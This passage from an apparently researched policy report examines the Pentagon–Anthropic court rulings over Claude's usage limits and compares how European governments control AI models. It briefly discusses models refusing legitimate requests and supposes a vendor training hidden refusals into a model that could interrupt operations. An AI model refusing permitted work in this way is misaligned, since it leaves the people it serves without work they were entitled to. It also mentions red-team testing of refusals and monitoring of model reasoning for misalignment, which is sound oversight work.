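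By the summer the government's argument had shifted to the next version of Claude. At a hearing in San Francisco on 30 July, its lawyers raised concerns about undisclosed guardrails that reflected the company's private view of morality, according to Lawfare. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to install it. A fault in a future model could not have been an emergency in March, and the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a fault.

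Tests can miss a rare refusal, though. If a new model refuses one in every 2,000 legitimate requests of a certain kind, a test of 1,000 such requests has about a 61% chance of finding no refusals. An operation with 10,000 such requests would still produce about five refusals. Katsas's worry has a sounder technical basis here than Lin's opinion might suggest.

But the calculation would be the same for a model from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Excluding one supplier does not reduce a risk that its replacements share, unless there is some reason to think that supplier is more likely to cause harm. Lin asked for that reason and found only that the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic. The majority in Washington was willing to let Hegseth predict for himself whether Anthropic was more likely to cause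 harm.

The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. Lin had to decide whether an American company was acting like an adversary, whereas section 4713 refers to any person. The courts also disagreed about retaliation, which the wording does not explain, since both applied the First Amendment to largely the same events.

### Where the case stands

Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from purchases covered by section 4713, even as a subcontractor. It cannot enforce the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the other agencies in the lawsuit cannot carry out Trump's order. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and GSA negotiated its new discount within weeks of the Washington ruling.

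On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that Hegseth wrongly skipped the notice Congress required. It also cites the conflict with Lin's ruling. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

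A majority of the court's active judges would have to agree to a full rehearing, and most such requests fail. Morse thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, but the conflict between two federal courts also helps Anthropic. If the full court takes the case, it will normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation will stay in force unless the judges suspend it.

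Clearinghouse listed the case as continuing in mid-November, and Morse was still awaiting a decision on 20 November.

In the San Francisco case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin refused to delay her final judgment by even seven days. The government normally has 60 days to appeal such a judgment, and it is unclear whether it has. If it does and the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin, the Supreme Court will have more reason to step in.

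### What neither court decided

Neither ruling gives the government a right to Claude's weights, which the Pentagon did not ask for in either case. Its victory in Washington allows it to stop buying from Anthropic, but not to take the company's property.

The courts also did not order Anthropic to remove a safeguard. If a judge upholds a designation, the company can still choose between keeping its terms and doing business with the Pentagon. Only the Defense Production Act might have removed that choice.

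Anthropic neither claimed nor won a right to keep a contract on its own terms, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Even if it had won completely in both courts, the company would have been entitled only to compete for work from a customer that has no duty to choose it.

No court has decided whether a refusal by the model breaches an "any lawful use" clause, whether a military use outside the policy would entitle Anthropic to damages, or whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

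### Incentives for other vendors

Other AI companies are more exposed to the D.C. Circuit's ruling than to Judge Lin's. The Pentagon can usually choose between the two laws, and if it chooses section 4713, any challenge goes to the D.C. Circuit. While that court's ruling stands, a Pentagon official who wants to exclude a supplier has little reason to use section 3252 and risk a ruling like Lin's. Civilian agencies have only section 4713, but a health department could try to use it against a developer whose model refuses medical questions.

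The threat of designation raises a vendor's expected cost of insisting on a usage limit. Suppose a vendor earns $50 million a year from a Pentagon contract and $150 million from defence contractors that build its model into military systems. If it keeps the limit and loses only the Pentagon contract, the limit costs it $50 million a year. If there is also a 30% chance of a designation that ends the other sales, the expected cost is $50 million + 0.3 × $150 million = $95 million a year. The Pentagon can therefore get better terms without designating anyone, as long as vendors believe it might.

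Companies do seem to believe this. Lin summarised a brief from trade associations as saying that their members feared similar action "without any prior findings or process". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with the company.

Anthropic survived, however. The government pointed to reports of its growing revenue in April and June, but Lin gave them little weight because her preliminary order was protecting the company by then. In November Anthropic went public in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A large company with mostly commercial customers can evidently refuse the Pentagon and prosper, though this will not reassure a start-up that sells only to defence contractors.

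Vendors may also become less candid. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is information a careful buyer should want. If a company expects such a warning to be quoted in a risk memo, it may give it later, more vaguely or not at all. Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies told Lin that the government's actions could chill professional debate about how AI might fail.

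A company could also accept every term the Pentagon wants and train its limits into the model, where they are harder to see. A hidden refusal could interrupt an operation and would give the Pentagon a much better case for a designation than it had against Anthropic.

A vendor that wants to keep a limit is probably safer if it agrees on the limit with the agency before the agency depends on its model, lists the requests the model is likely to refuse, supplies test prompts and promises help with switching to a rival. These steps would make an unexpected failure less likely. They would also give the agency a milder alternative to exclusion, and both laws require it to consider such alternatives.

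## How governments outside the United States keep control

The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with American laws because Anthropic is an American company. Other governments have no such power over the American developers that make the strongest models, and those developers also have to obey the US government. European governments have tried to keep some control through purchase contracts, agreements with developers they trust, and funding for models whose weights anyone can download.

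### What a vendor's home government can do

The clearest documented case is the US export-control directive of June 2026, when all customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including any foreign ministry that used them.

The US Commerce Department had already tried to require a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for companies based in close allies. It issued the rule in January 2025 and abandoned it that May, just before most of it was due to take effect.

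The US government has also cut off a friendly government from a service other than an AI model. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images, as the imaging company Maxar confirmed. The images came through a US government programme, so suspending access was easier than making a private company break a contract with a foreign customer. In a disputed case, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court.

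There is no known public case of the US government ordering an AI developer to cut off a particular ally or tamper with a model sold to one. European officials still take their dependence on American suppliers seriously. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a research briefing, warns that American firms dominate almost every major layer of software. It describes a regulation that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 3 June 2026 to reduce dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers. The proposal would create four assurance levels for the cloud services that public bodies buy.

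In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) expect the proposed act to preserve the status quo, partly because a legal test about preserving public order would effectively exclude some public-sector work. The proposal was still before the EU's legislators in mid-November, and some non-European companies call it discriminatory. Even if it passes, a European data centre would protect only the copy of an American model it already held, and the developer could still be unable to deliver the next version.

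### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission publishes contract terms that public bodies can copy when they buy AI. Its *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) cover systems that EU law treats as high-risk, such as one that helps decide who gets welfare benefits. A lighter set, described in the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, covers other systems. The terms are binding only once a buyer and a supplier put them in a contract, and a disclaimer describes them as a working document that does not reflect the Commission's official position.

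The buyer's rights are strongest for data. The buyer gets all rights in the data it provides and in anything the supplier collects or labels under the contract. The supplier may use this material only for the contract, unless an annex allows more, and must destroy it on request. The supplier keeps the rights in its own data sets but must provide copies on request, unless the annex exempts them. Since the definition covers "all data sets used in the development" of the system, a frontier developer that left the annex blank would have to give the buyer, on request, the trillions of words it trained on. No developer is likely to accept that, so a buyer of a frontier model will probably get much less than the standard text offers.

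The supplier must also provide enough documentation for the buyer or an outsider to check that the system meets the contract. This includes a description of any third-party pre-trained model in the system and its licence. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. Auditors can interview staff and visit the supplier's premises, and the buyer can publish their conclusions. These inspection rights are stronger than those in GSA's draft clause, which provides for automated tests. However, a supplier that is an integrator may have no right to let an auditor into the developer's offices.

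Buyers get less protection when a model changes. A "Substantial Modification" requires a new assessment and new documentation, but the term excludes changes the supplier planned in its original assessment. A supplier that listed routine model upgrades there could replace the model without doing either. The clauses set no notice period for a new version and give the buyer no right to test it alongside the old one or to refuse it.

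An optional clause requires the supplier to help explain how the system contributed to a decision about an individual. The supplier may have to disclose source code, data sets and the reasons for choosing "a particular model and its parameters". "Parameters" can mean weights, but the clause covers the supplier's reasons for choosing them, not a copy of them. A language model's source code doesn't contain the weights, so a buyer could receive everything on the list and still be unable to run the model.

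Nothing else in the clauses applies to the weights. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* that the official commentary leaves intellectual property and liability to the rest of the contract.

The clauses require human oversight, including a "stop" button or something similar, but leave the parties to specify the required accuracy and security measures in annexes. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticised an earlier draft for leaving such annexes nearly blank. A town council with no AI specialists would have to write the standards itself or accept whatever the supplier proposed.

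### When the customer takes on the developer's duties

The model clauses largely copy the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of high-risk systems. The Commission intended the clauses as a stopgap until the Act applied in full, but buyers will need them for longer than expected. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

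Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer becomes the provider and takes over those duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use that the original provider did not intend. For example, a welfare office that buys a chatbot for drafting letters and then has it score benefit claims would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has changed no weights. It would then have to manage the system's risks, document it and assess it.

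The original provider then normally has to supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access. It can avoid this by stating clearly beforehand that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A public buyer should therefore check for such a statement before signing.

Separate duties apply to the general-purpose model inside the system. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a customer as the provider of a modified model if its further training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment of text, so fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 300,000 claims of 1,000 fragments each takes

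6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations.

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶, more than 50,000 times as many. An agency could seriously weaken a model's refusals without becoming the model's provider. It would have the developer's duties only if its system were high-risk.

The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European armed forces have to get any comparable protection from their own rules and contracts.

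### France and Mistral

The French armed forces have chosen a domestic developer, Mistral AI of Paris. On 4 March 2025 the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a protocol with the company to conduct joint research and turn some of the results into products for the military. The Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) presented the partnership as a way to secure France's technological sovereignty.

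A purchasing agreement followed in December 2025. It runs for three years at an undisclosed price, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The armed forces and affiliated bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, can use Mistral's models, software and services under AMIAD's supervision. A framework agreement of this kind sets binding terms for orders placed under it.

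Mistral promised that its products would run "on France's own infrastructure", as Marchandon (2026) reports in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The company also said it would fine-tune models on defence data. These public statements do not specify whether the ministry may retrain the models itself, who owns the fine-tuned versions or who tests them for safety. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so the ministry could keep using and altering those models even if the agreement ended.

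The Ministère des Armées announced that its classified supercomputer near Paris has no internet connection and that only French citizens with security clearance maintain it. If Mistral's models run there, the company cannot change or disable them remotely, just as Anthropic cannot with Claude Gov. France still depends on American hardware technology, since the leading AI chips are American designs. Washington could block France from buying more chips, but that would not stop the ones already installed.

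*« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the forces were using Mistral's technology to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and help run a robotic unit called Pendragon. The public accounts of the agreement mention no bans like those Anthropic insisted on. Either the parties agreed on limits in private or the ministry alone decides how far such uses may go.

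France is also trying to avoid depending on any single supplier. In June the Ministère des Armées declared defence AI an "essential security interest", according to its *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). EU treaty law lets member states depart from ordinary procurement rules to protect such interests, so the declaration may make it easier to favour French companies. The arms procurement agency is reviewing its contract clauses to require open architectures that can take AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

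French civilian ministries have a looser arrangement. They tested Mistral's proprietary models on dedicated machines belonging to the French cloud company Outscale, in a trial due to run until June 2026. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) allotted up to €129,849.19 to the trial, whose results were meant to guide purchases from mid-2026. The machines had to meet SecNumCloud, a French security standard designed partly to protect data from foreign laws. Outscale holds the weights, so the ministries depend on it to keep the model running.

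### Britain's memoranda

The United Kingdom has signed memoranda with several developers, most of them American. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) dates from 13 February. Similar documents followed with OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December, and the UK has another with the Canadian company Cohere.

All four are voluntary and not legally binding. They are not purchase contracts, so a British department has to negotiate separately if it wants to specify where a model runs or who may fine-tune it. OpenAI says the government has already built a chatbot for small businesses on the company's commercial interface, which gives the government no access to the weights. Even the defence section of the Cohere memorandum offers only training, exchanges of good practice and help with policy.

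The memoranda's strongest commitments are on safety testing. Under a 36-month agreement with the UK government, Google DeepMind is to give the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, "priority technical access" to its frontier models. OpenAI's memorandum is more tentative and mentions a possible programme for sharing technical information. AISI and Google DeepMind had already worked together for two years, including on model testing, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Their new joint research includes monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misalignment.

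This access can improve a model's safety even though Britain cannot order changes. If AISI finds a way around a model's refusals and the developer fixes it, every customer benefits, including British departments. But the developer decides whether to fix it and could withdraw the access without breaking a contract. An American export restriction could also interrupt testing, though so far this is only a concern. Tech Policy Press' *UK deepens dependence on US tech with new OpenAI partnership* raises the concern that such partnerships embed American companies in public services. The memoranda do not prevent that, but they leave the government free to buy from another supplier.

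### Apertus and the price of full control

Switzerland has paid for its own model. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights and training code and documented the training data, so any government can use and alter the model without asking Switzerland.

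*Apertus* (2025), the project's technical report, estimates that training the larger version takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is about 8.8 million chip-hours, or nearly $18 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, excluding salaries, data preparation and failed experiments. The work also took many people. Besides its authors, the report thanks more than 30 individuals by name and teams at several organisations.

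Apertus is much less capable than the best commercial models. Its developers trained the larger version on 15 trillion fragments of text, which by the rule above took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A frontier model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have used nearly 50 times as many. The developers gave unusual attention to smaller languages such as Romansh, and Apertus may be good enough for sorting letters or translating forms. But it is a poor substitute for a frontier model in cyber defence or complicated analysis.

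Apertus is comparatively cheap to run. At two bytes per weight, the larger version takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Maintaining the model's safeguards is the harder commitment. The project's documentation advises users to check every six months for an updated filter that removes personal data from the model's answers, but nobody requires them to install it. A government that alters the model has to retest the model's refusals, run its own classifiers and respond when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. If this takes 15 specialists at $200,000 a year each, it costs $3 million a year, however many officials use the model. Small countries could reasonably share such a team.

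### The six powers compared

The table compares a purchase under the EU clauses, the French military's agreement with Mistral, and a public model with open weights. It omits Britain's memoranda, which would add information only to the row on inspection.

| Power | EU model clauses | France and Mistral | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | While the supplier provides the service | On French infrastructure, under the agreement | On any suitable machines |
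| Copy | No right to the weights | Probably possible technically; legal right not public | Yes |
| Change | Supplier, unless the contract adds rights | Mistral fine-tunes; the ministry's own rights are not public | Yes |
| Inspect | Documents, logs and audits | Outside tests possible; deeper rights not public | Weights, code and documented training data |
| Replace | No right to refuse a new version | The ministry probably decides what to install, but needs Mistral for successors | Free to switch, but someone must fund the next version |
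| Switch off | Buyer can stop using it; the host can also cut it off | French authorities | Government, for its own copy |

Open weights give a government the most control over a model's safety behaviour. The government can strengthen or remove the model's refusals, test the result and keep that exact version for as long as it likes. Whether the model becomes safer depends on the government's skill and intentions, because the developer cannot stop it from removing safeguards.

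For work that needs a more capable model, the French arrangement is probably the best compromise, provided the unpublished terms let the ministry retrain and test what it runs. Few countries have a domestic developer like Mistral. A government that has to buy from abroad could combine audit rights like the EU's, a copy of the weights on its own machines, and British-style testing before each new version, if the developer and its home government agreed.
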